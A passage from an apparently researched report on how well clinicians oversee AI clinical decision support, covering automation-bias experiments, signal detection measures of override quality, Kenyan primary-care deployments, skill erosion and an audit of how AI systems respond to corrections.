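The most favourable result comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 radiologists to four groups and gave everyone the same 20 cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left in GPT-4's own mistakes and added none.

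Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them judge when the diagnosis was wrong. But when both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as when they saw only the diagnosis (30.6%). Those who saw a list followed its top diagnosis 80.0% of the time in such cases.

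The step-by-step version's advice was also correct more often, in 80% of cases compared with 75% for the plain version. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for the step-by-step version after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. The advantage was no longer significant when they compared only cases where all three versions were right or all three were wrong, but this excluded the cases where the format mattered most.

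Citations should be more useful than explanations, because a doctor can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), using CORA, a system that searches medical guidelines and textbooks and links its answer to the passages it used. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions alone. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, rated whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

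However, the citations also made some wrong answers more persuasive. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer kept their own in 23 of 25 decisions, whereas those who thought at least one did kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A source can look convincing because it discusses the right disease or drug, even though it cannot truly support a wrong answer.

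The numbers are small, and the researchers did not experimentally vary the quality of the citations. A physician who already doubted her answer may have judged the citation more generously and been more likely to change her mind. The study also had no group without CORA, so part of the overall improvement could have come from answering each question twice.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic experiment, which put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter who played the nurse. Each physician treated six simulated sepsis patients. They chose doses of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), saw a recommendation that supposedly came from an AI, and could then change their doses. They also said whether they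 would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe because they proposed extreme doses. The companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, describes a pilot in which other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe ratings.

The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, far more than in most vignette studies. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for half of the physicians, recorded 37% more fixations on unsafe recommendations than on safe ones. But the physicians did not look more at the explanations when a recommendation was unsafe, or return to the chart and monitor to investigate. They probably recognised the extreme doses from their own knowledge, in which case the explanations contributed little.

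The evidence on training is weaker. Every physician in the Pakistan trial had taken the 20-hour course, so the trial shows that the course did not fully protect them but cannot show whether it helped. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to take the course before or after the test.

Learning on the job may not be enough either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a treatment. The treatment worked equally well for everyone, but the physicians struggled to learn this from the outcomes they saw. Learning that an AI system is wrong should be even harder on a ward, where feedback often comes late or not at all.

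Experience clearly helped in the mammogram study but not in the simulated ward. In the ward, senior physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and juniors 79%, a difference that was not significant. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for seniors. If a request for senior help counts as catching the error, juniors caught 94% and seniors 91%. A hospital that tests its doctors should therefore record requests for help as well as rejections.

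Experts can also be too sceptical. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a study of Barrett's oesophagus (a condition that can lead to cancer), examiners disregarded a correct AI suggestion and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

### Measuring how well clinicians tell right from wrong

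An assessor needs both the share of wrong advice that a doctor rejects and the share of right advice, because she could catch every error by rejecting everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how well people pick out a signal from noise, combines the two. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that clinicians reject, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that they reject. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the difference between them on a transformed scale:

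d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. d′ is 0 if clinicians reject right and wrong outputs equally often, and it rises as they get better at telling the two apart.

Suppose two teams each review 200 AI recommendations, of which 40 are wrong and 160 are right.

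| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 24 of 40 (60%) | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Right outputs rejected | 16 of 160 (10%) | 32 of 160 (20%) |
| All outputs rejected | 40 of 200 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| d′ | 0.25 − (−1.28) = about 1.5 | −0.84 − (−0.84) = 0 |

Both teams override 20% of the recommendations, but Team A is fairly good at finding the wrong ones, while Team B does no better than chance.

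The difference could determine whether having an overseer is worthwhile. If rejecting a wrong output always led to a right decision, and rejecting a right output always led to a wrong one, Team A would make 32 wrong decisions, 16 by accepting errors and 16 by rejecting good advice. That is fewer than the 40 errors the AI would make alone. Team B would make 64, so patients would be safer if nobody reviewed the AI's recommendations. In practice, clinicians who reject a recommendation may choose another reasonable treatment, which would improve both teams' results.

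Team B is plausible. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw a list of diagnoses with a wrong explanation rejected the advice 20% of the time when the top diagnosis was wrong and 25% of the time when it was right. These figures come from only a few cases, but they show no sign that these radiologists could tell good advice from bad.

The physicians studied by Festor and colleagues stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations and 29% of safe ones, which gives a d′ of 0.95 + 0.55, or about 1.5. That matches Team A's d′, but the physicians rejected advice more often. At their rates, a team would reject about 33 of the 40 wrong outputs and 46 of the 160 right ones. It would catch nine more errors than Team A and make 30 more needless rejections.

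This caution is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about three times as bad as rejecting good advice. Missing an error is surely that bad when the AI recommends a dangerous dose of a vasopressor, but it may not be when the AI suggests a repeat blood test. A pass mark based on d′ alone would not distinguish the two teams, so a hospital should set separate limits for the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

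The 29% false alarm rate is also hard to interpret, because nobody knows the best individual doses of fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. A physician who stopped a safe recommendation may have had a good alternative in mind. False alarm rates are most informative when there is one right answer.

Team A faced only 40 errors, so its d′ is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 2.0 even if every decision is independent. If a team catches every error, z(100%) is infinite, so analysts have to adjust the counts slightly, for instance by adding half a case to each. The formula also gives every error the same weight, whether it would kill the patient or delay her discharge by an hour.

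Chanda and colleagues used a different pair of measures, which count only the decisions that the advice could have changed. Physicians who were wrong at first switched to CORA's correct answer in 110 of 171 decisions (64%). Physicians who were right at first kept their answer when CORA's was wrong in 31 of 48 (65%). An advantage is that a doctor gets no credit for accepting advice she already agreed with. But the assessor has to record an answer before the doctor sees the advice, and committing to an answer may make her less willing to change it.

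Asking clinicians how much they trust the system is cheaper than observing what they do, but it is a poor substitute. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants reported less trust on average in the incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, who found that participants relied little on AI overall, and more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. Results from one profession and task therefore don't reliably predict results in another.

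### Usability validation as a precedent

Regulators already use simulation to judge whether people can operate medical devices safely. Before a device such as an infusion pump goes on sale in the United States, the FDA commonly expects its manufacturer to run a human factors validation test.

The manufacturer first identifies the critical tasks, those that could cause serious harm if a user performs them wrongly or not at all, such as entering the dose on an infusion pump. Representative users then perform these tasks with the final version of the device under simulated real-use conditions. The FDA recommends at least 15 participants for each distinct user group, so at least 30 for a device used by both nurses and patients. Observers record every error and near miss, and ask participants afterwards what went wrong. The manufacturer then has to work out whether the design contributed and whether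 it can reduce the risk further.

Testing 15 participants makes sense for finding common problems. If a problem affects 10% of users, the chance that all 15 participants avoid it is 0.9^15, or about 21%, so the test has about a 79% chance of revealing it. That chance falls to 54% for a problem that affects 5% of users and to 14% for one that affects 1%.

Fifteen users are too few to show that a problem is rare. Even if none of them makes a particular error, the true rate could be as high as 18% at the 95% confidence level. The test finds faults in a design but does not measure how often they occur, so observers concentrate on the causes of each failure.

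Manufacturers could extend this method to clinical decision support by treating "notice and reject an unsafe recommendation" as a critical task. In a test of a sepsis adviser, the system could recommend a dangerous vasopressor dose, and observers could ask each doctor who accepted it what information they had looked at. If several said the screen hid the latest blood pressure, the manufacturer would know to fix the display. The draft European standard could use this procedure in its clause on testing for automation bias.

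Automation bias is harder to eliminate than a confusing button. It varies with workload, the type of error and how much the doctor trusts the system, and redesigning the screen may only reduce it. Manufacturers could use groups of about 15 people to find and fix design problems, then run a larger test with many right and wrong outputs to estimate the hit rate and false alarm rate.

### Do these experiments resemble real work?

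In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers put too much weight on trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They criticize their own earlier work for this too.

One of their objections is that clinicians often do something between accepting and rejecting advice. A doctor who sees a recommendation for more fluids and a higher vasopressor dose may give the fluids, wait an hour and reconsider the drug. A study that records only "accept" or "reject" misclassifies this sensible decision. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* that existing studies mostly use static recommendations, whereas a patient's care consists of many decisions as new results arrive.

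Sivaraman and colleagues also point out that a system may be used differently in an experiment than on a ward. Participants typically review a case, sometimes give a first opinion, and then see the AI's advice. A real alert might interrupt a doctor during another task, or appear after she has placed the order, too late to help. The AI's task may also be only a small part of the doctor's. Wrong advice that leads her to order another test or see the patient again sooner could improve the outcome, although the experimenters would count it as having misled her.

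Their last objection is that clinicians use AI in ways nobody planned, such as showing an explanation to a patient or justifying a decision to a colleague. This is a good reason not to judge a system's overall value by reliance alone. The objection matters less for human command, because a system that helps with communication still needs someone to catch its dangerous errors.

Some evidence suggests that clinicians may behave differently in real care than in vignettes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between the clinical notes of physicians who received a chatbot's assessment and those of physicians who did not, and so no sign that physicians simply copied it. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial cannot show how many wrong assessments the physicians would have caught.

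The main reply to the critics is that researchers cannot ethically plant a serious error in a real patient's care. They could wait for errors to occur, but serious ones should be rare, and reviewers may identify them only after a patient has been harmed. For the most dangerous errors, simulation is the only safe way to give many doctors the same wrong advice and compare their responses.

That reply justifies using simulation, but not every simplification in a study's design. Sivaraman and colleagues propose keeping reliance measures but using them in more realistic tasks. Researchers can let clinicians write their own diagnosis instead of choosing "accept" or "reject", as Spitzer and colleagues did, or record clinicians' requests for help, as Festor and colleagues did. They can also have the software offer suggestions during a simulated spoken consultation, while the physician is still gathering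 information, as in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Even the simulated ward lacked time pressure, an important part of hospital life. Festor and colleagues also acknowledge that using extreme doses may have inflated the share of unsafe recommendations that physicians stopped.

Testing the doctor alone in a simulation can also make oversight look worse than it is. On a real ward, a pharmacist may question a wrong antibiotic, a nurse may notice the patient getting worse, and a blood culture may contradict the diagnosis two days later. Simulating the whole team would cost more, but it would show whether colleagues catch the errors the doctor misses. The assessor should still report the doctor's result separately, because a pharmacist who corrects most of the doctor's mistakes during the day may not be there at night.

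## Measuring oversight in live care

In live care, an assessor has to find the AI's errors and then work out what clinicians did about each one, whereas experimenters know which advice is wrong because they planted the errors. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, did this for 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. They counted 115 actively harmful recommendations, and 67 of these appeared at least partly in the clinician's final notes.

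### Sixty-seven of 115

Penda Health, a private social enterprise, runs the clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a non-physician who may diagnose and prescribe independently. Officers could ask for advice by clicking a button called AI Consult in the patient's record. The software sent the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and displayed its comments on diagnosis, tests and treatment, which the officer could follow or ignore.

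From July to September 2024, officers used the tool in 36,670 of 78,366 consultations. Agweyu and colleagues studied a random sample of 1,469 consultations in which the officer had asked for the most detailed feedback. Officers entered notes before requesting feedback, so the records show their view of the patient before and after the advice. The researchers chose the sample afterwards, so the officers probably behaved more naturally than participants in a simulation.

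Thirty Kenyan physicians judged the records after attending a half-day workshop and rating 30 practice records. The researchers compared the practice ratings with answers agreed by four other physicians. All 30 physicians passed, but the pass mark was lenient, since up to half of a physician's answers could be one step away from the agreed answer. The physicians looked for wrong or missing diagnoses, unsuitable drugs, doses or tests, and other safety problems. They rated 37 of the 115 harmful recommendations as major concerns and the other 78 as minor.

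In their judgment, officers fully adopted 25 of the potentially harmful recommendations, partly adopted 42 and did not act on 48. Penda's clinical quality team checked follow-up records and incident reports and found no patient who had been harmed as a result.

The share that got through, 58%, has a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 67%, which accounts only for chance. Most records had a single judge. A second physician independently rated a random 10%, or about 147 records, which would contain only 11 or 12 harmful recommendations at the overall rate, too few to estimate kappa for harm precisely. One physician contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns.

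A later audit of the major concerns raises a bigger problem. Many were judgment calls, and in most of them the AI had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment already in the officer's notes. If the officer then kept that treatment, the harmful advice counted as reaching the final notes, even though the error was originally hers. The 67 cases therefore probably mix errors that the AI introduced with errors that it failed to correct. Only the errors it introduced test whether clinicians can resist bad advice.

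Agweyu and colleagues report that officers acted on 58% of the harmful advice (67 out of 115) but only 22% of the beneficial advice. That gives a d′, the signal detection measure of how well they told good advice from bad, of about −1, which is worse than chance. Chen and colleagues cite the harmful-advice figure alongside research on automation bias. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit simple inertia, since officers made no AI-induced change in 62% of all encounters. An officer who never changes her notes will ignore every useful correction and will appear to adopt every harmful comment that agrees with them. A fairer count would cover only harmful advice that contradicted or added to the first notes.

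Some of the 67 cases were still failures of oversight. In one published example, an officer followed harmful advice and prescribed an inappropriate antibiotic. The officers also had a reason to ignore good advice. In a parallel study, they told researchers that they lost confidence in the tool when its suggestions did not fit local conditions, such as when it recommended tests that the clinics could not do.

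### What the logs can show

Few hospitals can hire 30 physicians to read records, but most already have logs. The log entries below are invented, and each could mean at least two things.

| Log entry | Possible meanings | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors override 5% of outputs | They catch the AI's errors, or they reject good advice | An independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong, among both accepted and rejected outputs |
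| Median review takes 20 seconds | A quick expert check, or no check | The time a proper check takes, and which records the doctor opened beforehand |
| 90% of overrides give the reason "not clinically appropriate" | The reason is true, or it is the first item in the menu | A sample of the patients' records |
| Two cases a month go to a senior doctor | Few cases are difficult, or juniors are afraid to call | A count of the cases that met the escalation rule |
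| Nobody shut the system down all year | Nothing went wrong, or nobody noticed | A list of known failures, and the results of a drill |

The override rate is especially easy to misread, as a later trial at the same clinics shows. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a new version of AI Consult, which commented on the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

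Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts. Officers had followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the advice safe and appropriate in 918 cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. They judged the officer's response to be justified in only 284. The override rate of 23% could therefore be mistaken for healthy independence if reported without these judgments.

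At least 439 of the 716 unjustified responses must have been failures to follow safe advice in full, since at most 195 could have been cases of full adherence and at most 82 could have involved neutral or unsafe advice. At these clinics, a higher override rate would mostly have meant more neglected warnings.

Review time is no easier to interpret. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups of the trial. The officers may have absorbed the advice quickly or barely read it.

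### Estimating how often the AI is wrong

A hospital can get the missing information by having reviewers check a sample of cases. They need cases where doctors accepted the AI's output as well as cases where they rejected it, because the errors nobody noticed are all among the accepted ones. The reviewers should use only the information available at the time, without knowing what the doctor decided. They should also write down their own view before they see the AI's output, since they are prone to automation bias too.

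Suppose doctors accept 9,500 of a sepsis adviser's 10,000 recommendations in a year and reject 500. Reviewers check 200 from each group and find that 8 of the accepted recommendations (4%) and 120 of the rejected ones (60%) were wrong. At these rates, doctors accepted about 380 wrong recommendations over the year and rejected about 300. They therefore rejected about 300 of the 680 wrong recommendations, a hit rate of 44%. They also rejected about 200 of the 9,320 correct recommendations, a false alarm rate of 2%.

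The hit rate is much less certain than it looks. With 8 errors among 200 accepted cases, the true error rate in that group could be between about 1.7% and 7.7%. The doctors may have missed between 165 and 734 errors, which puts the hit rate between 29% and 65% even before allowing for uncertainty about the rejected cases. Most of the review effort should go to the accepted cases, though hospitals may be tempted to review mainly the overrides because these are few and interesting.

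The estimate also goes out of date. A new model version may make fewer errors or different ones, and doctors may need time to notice. The log should record the version behind each recommendation so reviewers don't combine results from different versions.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measures based on logs are especially vulnerable to this because doctors can change the numbers without checking anything more carefully.

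If managers at the same hospital, worried about rubber-stamping, demanded an override rate of 10%, the doctors could meet the target by rejecting 500 more recommendations at random. Since 4% of the accepted recommendations were wrong, they would catch about 20 more errors and reject about 480 correct recommendations. The override rate would double, but the hit rate would rise only from 44% to 47%.

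A target for a low override rate would be worse than one for a high rate. If the provider's contract treats a low rate as proof of accuracy, managers have a reason to discourage overrides. Other targets can also be met without improving oversight. Doctors can meet a minimum review time by leaving the window open while they do something else, and a quota for escalations will lead them to send senior doctors trivial questions.

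A hospital can use logs to decide where to review cases, and base the oversight score on the reviewed cases. If one ward's override rate falls from 6% to 1% in a month, reviewers should take a larger sample there. They may find that a software update removed a common error, or that three experienced doctors have left. Reporting the hit rate and the false alarm rate together also helps.

### A prostate scan that no radiologist reads

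Override logs are even less informative when no clinician sees the output. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* (Shojaei, Yakar and colleagues, 2026) is a legal analysis of such a case, a semi-autonomous system for prostate MRI scans, and reports no clinical data. (MDR stands for the Medical Device Regulation, and SaMD for software as a medical device.)

The software sorts scans into three groups. If it confidently finds no significant cancer, its output becomes the final diagnosis and no radiologist reads the scan. A radiologist reads the scan if the software finds no significant cancer but with low confidence, or if it finds that significant cancer is likely. Staff should also send scans for manual review when images are missing, corrupted or distorted.

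The most important oversight decision in this design is probably the confidence threshold the software must meet before it rules out cancer, and someone has to set it before the first patient arrives. A stricter threshold sends more scans to radiologists, so it should miss fewer cancers but save less time. Shojaei and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of AI triage cut radiologists' workload by 12.5%, but they do not propose a threshold.

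Users must be able to override the software. If the image is poor or the output does not seem to match the scan, the user sends the case to a radiologist and records why. A ruled-out case can also be escalated later, for example when new clinical information makes cancer more likely. The record should then contain the original output, the decision to escalate and the reason.

Someone has to notice a problem before they can override the AI. Shojaei and colleagues rely partly on MRI operators, who can flag poor images, and on urologists and pathologists, who can report findings that contradict the AI. An operator may well spot a blurred scan but is unlikely to spot a small tumour on a clear one. The override rate for ruled-out scans will therefore be close to zero whether the software is excellent or dangerous.

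Their solution is for radiologists to check a random sample of the ruled-out scans. If 2% of those scans contain a significant cancer, a department that checks 50 has a 36% chance of finding none, even if its radiologists recognise every cancer they see. It would have to check about 150 to bring that chance below 5%.

After release, the hospital and the manufacturer would also monitor:

- the AI's decisions, its confidence scores, the model version and the scanner settings
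- users' actions and overrides, and any misses and near misses
- trends, such as more obvious advanced cancers receiving low-confidence results
- clusters of missed cancers, which the hospital should report as a suspected serious incident
- each software update, including who approved it and what they checked

If the software starts to miss cancers under one scanner protocol, the hospital can switch off the rule-out pathway for that protocol and send those scans to radiologists. This partial shutdown is more practical than a single stop button, and an assessor could ask to watch the hospital rehearse it.

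The AI Act requires hospitals and manufacturers to keep logs for at least six months, which looks too short for prostate cancer because a missed case may take years to be discovered. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months may be unable to reconstruct why the software ruled the patient out.

Shojaei and colleagues argue that having an expert review every scan would defeat the purpose of the system, and that constant vigilance is hard to sustain. They would match the amount of oversight to the software's autonomy, provided that the software rules out cancer about as reliably as expert radiologists. But AESIA's guide usually recommends that a person validate each action in high-risk uses. The selective approach seems better for a task with many easy negatives, but only if the random checks take place, because otherwise nobody oversees the ruled-out patients.

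### What early studies should report about users

Hospitals usually learn from a small early study how clinicians use a new system, but many such studies report the software's accuracy and little about the people using it. DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline meant to correct this, lists 17 AI-specific items and ten general ones that researchers should report when they first evaluate AI decision support in live care. More than 120 experts took part in each of the two survey rounds used to develop it.

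The guideline treats users as participants in the study, alongside the patients. Researchers should report:

- how they recruited the users, who the users were, and what training they received
- how often users worked with the system, and whether they used it as intended
- how often users agreed with its recommendations, when and why they departed from them, and whether the advice changed their minds
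- errors by users as well as by the software, and any risk or harm to patients
- how usable the system was, and how users' performance changed with practice

The item on agreement is the most useful for judging oversight. To show that advice changed a clinician's mind, researchers need a record of what she thought beforehand, and the notes in the Kenyan clinics provided one. The reasons were harder to establish because, as Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge, the notes do not show what an officer was already thinking but had not yet written down. Researchers running a prospective study could ask her. Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) followed DECIDE-AI in *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, a prospective study of an AI adviser for newborn care at two public facilities in Kenya.

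DECIDE-AI sets standards for reporting only. It has no pass marks, and researchers can satisfy the item on changes in users' performance by saying they did not study them and explaining why. DECIDE-AI also leaves out users' trust in the system and the interpretability of its output, because the experts who developed it knew of no accepted way to measure either. An assessor can use a DECIDE-AI report as evidence, but a complete report may still describe poor oversight.

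### Can clinicians still work without the AI?

Human command includes the ability to work without the system, which none of the log measures covers. This ability should be a separate sub-requirement, because a doctor can supervise an AI well today while losing the skills she would need if it failed. She often uses the same skills to notice the AI's mistakes, so losing them could eventually weaken oversight too.

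The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% CI, 1.6 to 10.5).

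If the AI caused the drop, three months of using it part of the time was enough to make experienced doctors worse at working without it. But this was an observational study, and patients or workloads may have differed between the two periods. It's also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort. Doctors used to seeing highlights on the screen may search less actively without them, and might recover within a week. A hospital would need to know which it was, because lost skill requires retraining, but regular sessions without the AI might be enough to change habits.

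In their report of the later trial in Kenya, Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills, and they call for research on designs that prevent this. Their trial cannot show whether such erosion occurred. The control group, which worked without AI Consult, wrote poorer notes than the group that had it. But many clinicians in the control group had probably used the earlier version, which Penda introduced in February 2024. Their poorer notes could reflect the loss of a helpful tool, a decline in their own skills, or both. Telling these apart would require a measurement of their unaided work from before February 2024.

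A hospital should measure unaided performance before it switches the AI on, because it cannot recover that baseline later. It can then repeat the measurement every year under the same conditions. For common procedures, it can use routine results from sessions without AI. Detecting a fall from 28% to 22% with 80% probability takes about 800 procedures in each period, so the result would usually describe a department rather than an individual doctor. For conditions like sepsis, where withholding a useful alert could endanger patients, simulated cases with the alert switched off are safer.

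The threshold should depend on how the hospital would cope with an outage. A hospital that can call in extra specialists can accept some decline, but if the night doctor would be alone with the patients, her unaided performance has to be good enough to keep them safe.

### Is the human in the loop only symbolic?

In *Who's really in the loop?*, a Lancet Viewpoint published on 6 June 2026, Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that human-in-the-loop oversight works more as "symbolic reassurance" than as real protection, according to HIFA's notice about the article, *The Lancet* (2026). Time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce it to superficial reviews and quick approvals.

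*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), a BMJ analysis, describes the burdens and risks of overriding an AI tool. An endocrinologist examines a lump in a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and considers it a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. Rejecting it means documenting the decision, reassuring the patient and justifying the lack of a biopsy, and the patient suffers if the AI turns out to be right. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that relying on the clinician in this way shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

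There is also evidence that clinicians catch errors. The officers in the Kenyan safety study did not act on 48 of the 115 harmful recommendations, and in one published case an officer overrode unsafe advice, reached the correct diagnosis and referred the patient. In the simulated intensive care ward described earlier, physicians stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations.

The later trial is limited evidence that the officers' oversight kept patients safe. Reviewers linked none of its 33 serious adverse events to the AI. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, with no significant difference after adjustment. The officers may have protected patients from bad advice, but the advice was rarely unsafe, so patients might have done just as well if the officers had followed all of it. The trial was also too small to rule out rare harms.

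Sometimes the AI catches the clinician's errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, describes AI Consult as a safety net for clinicians and reports that those who used it made fewer errors. The Kenyan officers ignored good advice in far more cases than they followed bad advice, which is a reason not to conclude from the Lancet argument that clinicians should simply trust the software less.

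Both sides may be right about different workplaces. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen that sets four conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and a practical ability to intervene. Time is the easiest of these to measure, but Sterz and colleagues' list has no separate condition for it. An intensive care physician with one patient and an obviously extreme dose meets all four conditions, while a doctor with three minutes to review 60 proposals lacks the time to assess them.

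An assessor can therefore test whether oversight in a particular hospital is symbolic by checking whether its doctors reject wrong advice more often than right advice. Doctors who do may still miss too many errors. A hit rate of 42%, like that of the Kenyan officers, would be far too low if the missed errors could kill patients.

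## The ClinTraj audit of clinical decisions and corrections

Assessors calculating a hit rate count an error as caught once a doctor rejects the AI's advice. But some systems keep advising on the same patient for days, and their next recommendation may be no better than the rejected one. In a November 2026 preprint, Chen and colleagues examined what happens after a rejection, using an audit procedure they call ClinTraj.

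### Replaying a patient's stay

The audit covers 300 cases: 96 cardiology admissions to a teaching hospital in China, 96 admissions from MIMIC-IV (a database of American hospital records) and 108 teaching cases from ASCENT, a public collection. The researchers divided each case into checkpoints, usually one for each day or stage that brought new results. At each checkpoint, an AI system saw only the results available by then and its own earlier decisions, not the real clinicians' opinions or plans. It then proposed diagnoses, tests, treatment and whether to keep the patient in hospital.

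Raters scored each decision for clinical validity and potential harm. Clinical validity runs from 0 (unacceptable) through 1 (suboptimal but defensible) to 2 (acceptable). Potential harm runs from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), and a harm rating of 2 or 3 marks a decision as potentially unsafe. The ratings are separate because a decision can be unjustifiable but harmless, like a needless blood test, or defensible but risky, like some operations. Raters considered every part of a decision, including important omissions, and the worst part determined the rating.

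A language model rated every decision. Because its ratings might be wrong, a pool of ten annotators with clinical backgrounds also rated a sample of 300 complete runs. A run is one system's path through one case. Each of the 1,372 decisions in the sample received independent ratings from three annotators, and the main results are based on these human ratings.

Many runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one potentially unsafe decision. This was true of 55.2% of such runs on the Chinese hospital's cases, 76.2% on the American records and 39.6% on the teaching cases. On the Chinese cases, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis in 91.6% of runs, but 35.2% of those successful runs included a potentially unsafe decision. A hospital that checks only final diagnoses would miss these decisions.

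The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action, which accounted for 42.0% of the failures that raters identified. Omissions make oversight difficult because the doctor has to notice the missing test herself, with no AI recommendation to reject.

### Four responses to the same error

For the oversight part of the audit, the researchers found the first actionable error in each run. This was the first decision before the final checkpoint that the language model rated as unacceptable or potentially unsafe, or that relied on an invented or not yet available fact. They kept everything up to that point the same and then continued the case in four ways:

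- The system received no feedback.
- It received a bare rejection, which told it to reconsider but not what was wrong.
- It received a structured correction stating the problem, the right action, the reasons and acceptable next steps, and withdrawing any false facts.
- It received the same correction in ordinary prose.

The researchers followed each continuation for two more checkpoints. Annotators then rated 150 of these events, 50 from each source, without knowing which continuation had received which feedback.

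An error counted as resolved if it was gone by the next checkpoint. Defensible recovery also required the whole new decision to be at least defensible, with nothing potentially unsafe in it. The annotators also recorded any new potentially unsafe problem, unrelated to the original error, at either of the two checkpoints.

| Feedback | Error resolved | Defensible recovery | New potentially unsafe problem |
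|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | Not given | 16.0% |
| Bare rejection | 24.8% | 15.0% | 19.7% |
| Structured correction | 73.6% | 56.0% | 30.2% |
| Same content in prose | 72.6% | Not given | Not given |

Bare rejection resolved barely more errors than no feedback. About a quarter of the errors disappeared either way, perhaps because new results helped the system correct itself. Structured correction resolved 48.8 percentage points more errors than bare rejection (95% CI, 38.9 to 58.7). Corrections written in prose worked about as well, so the content of a correction mattered more than its format.

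However, new problems were also more common after a structured correction, by 10.5 points (95% CI, 1.9 to 19.1). Suppose an AI fails to treat a suspected heart attack, and a reviewer correctly advises it to start a blood thinner. The next day's results rule out a heart attack and show that the patient is bleeding, but the AI continues the drug, which is now dangerous, because the correction recommended it.

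Chen and colleagues offer some evidence for this explanation. Claims unsupported by the latest results made up 21% of the new problems after structured corrections and 13% after bare rejections. But if each affected event had one new problem, such claims would account for only about 4 of the 10.5 extra points, leaving the rest unexplained.

The higher rate of new problems after a structured correction does not make bare rejection safer. After a bare rejection, the original error persisted in about three-quarters of events, and a persisting error does not count as new. A fairer comparison is the share of events in which the error disappeared, the next decision was defensible and no new unsafe problem appeared at either checkpoint. That share was 39.6% after a structured correction and at most 15.0% after a bare rejection, since only 15.0% of bare-rejection events reached a defensible recovery,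 with or without new problems.

The results also show why an assessor should keep watching after a correction. In about 16% of events, the decision immediately after a structured correction was defensible, but a new unsafe problem appeared one checkpoint later. An assessor who stopped at the first checkpoint would have recorded these events as successes.

### What a reject button leaves out

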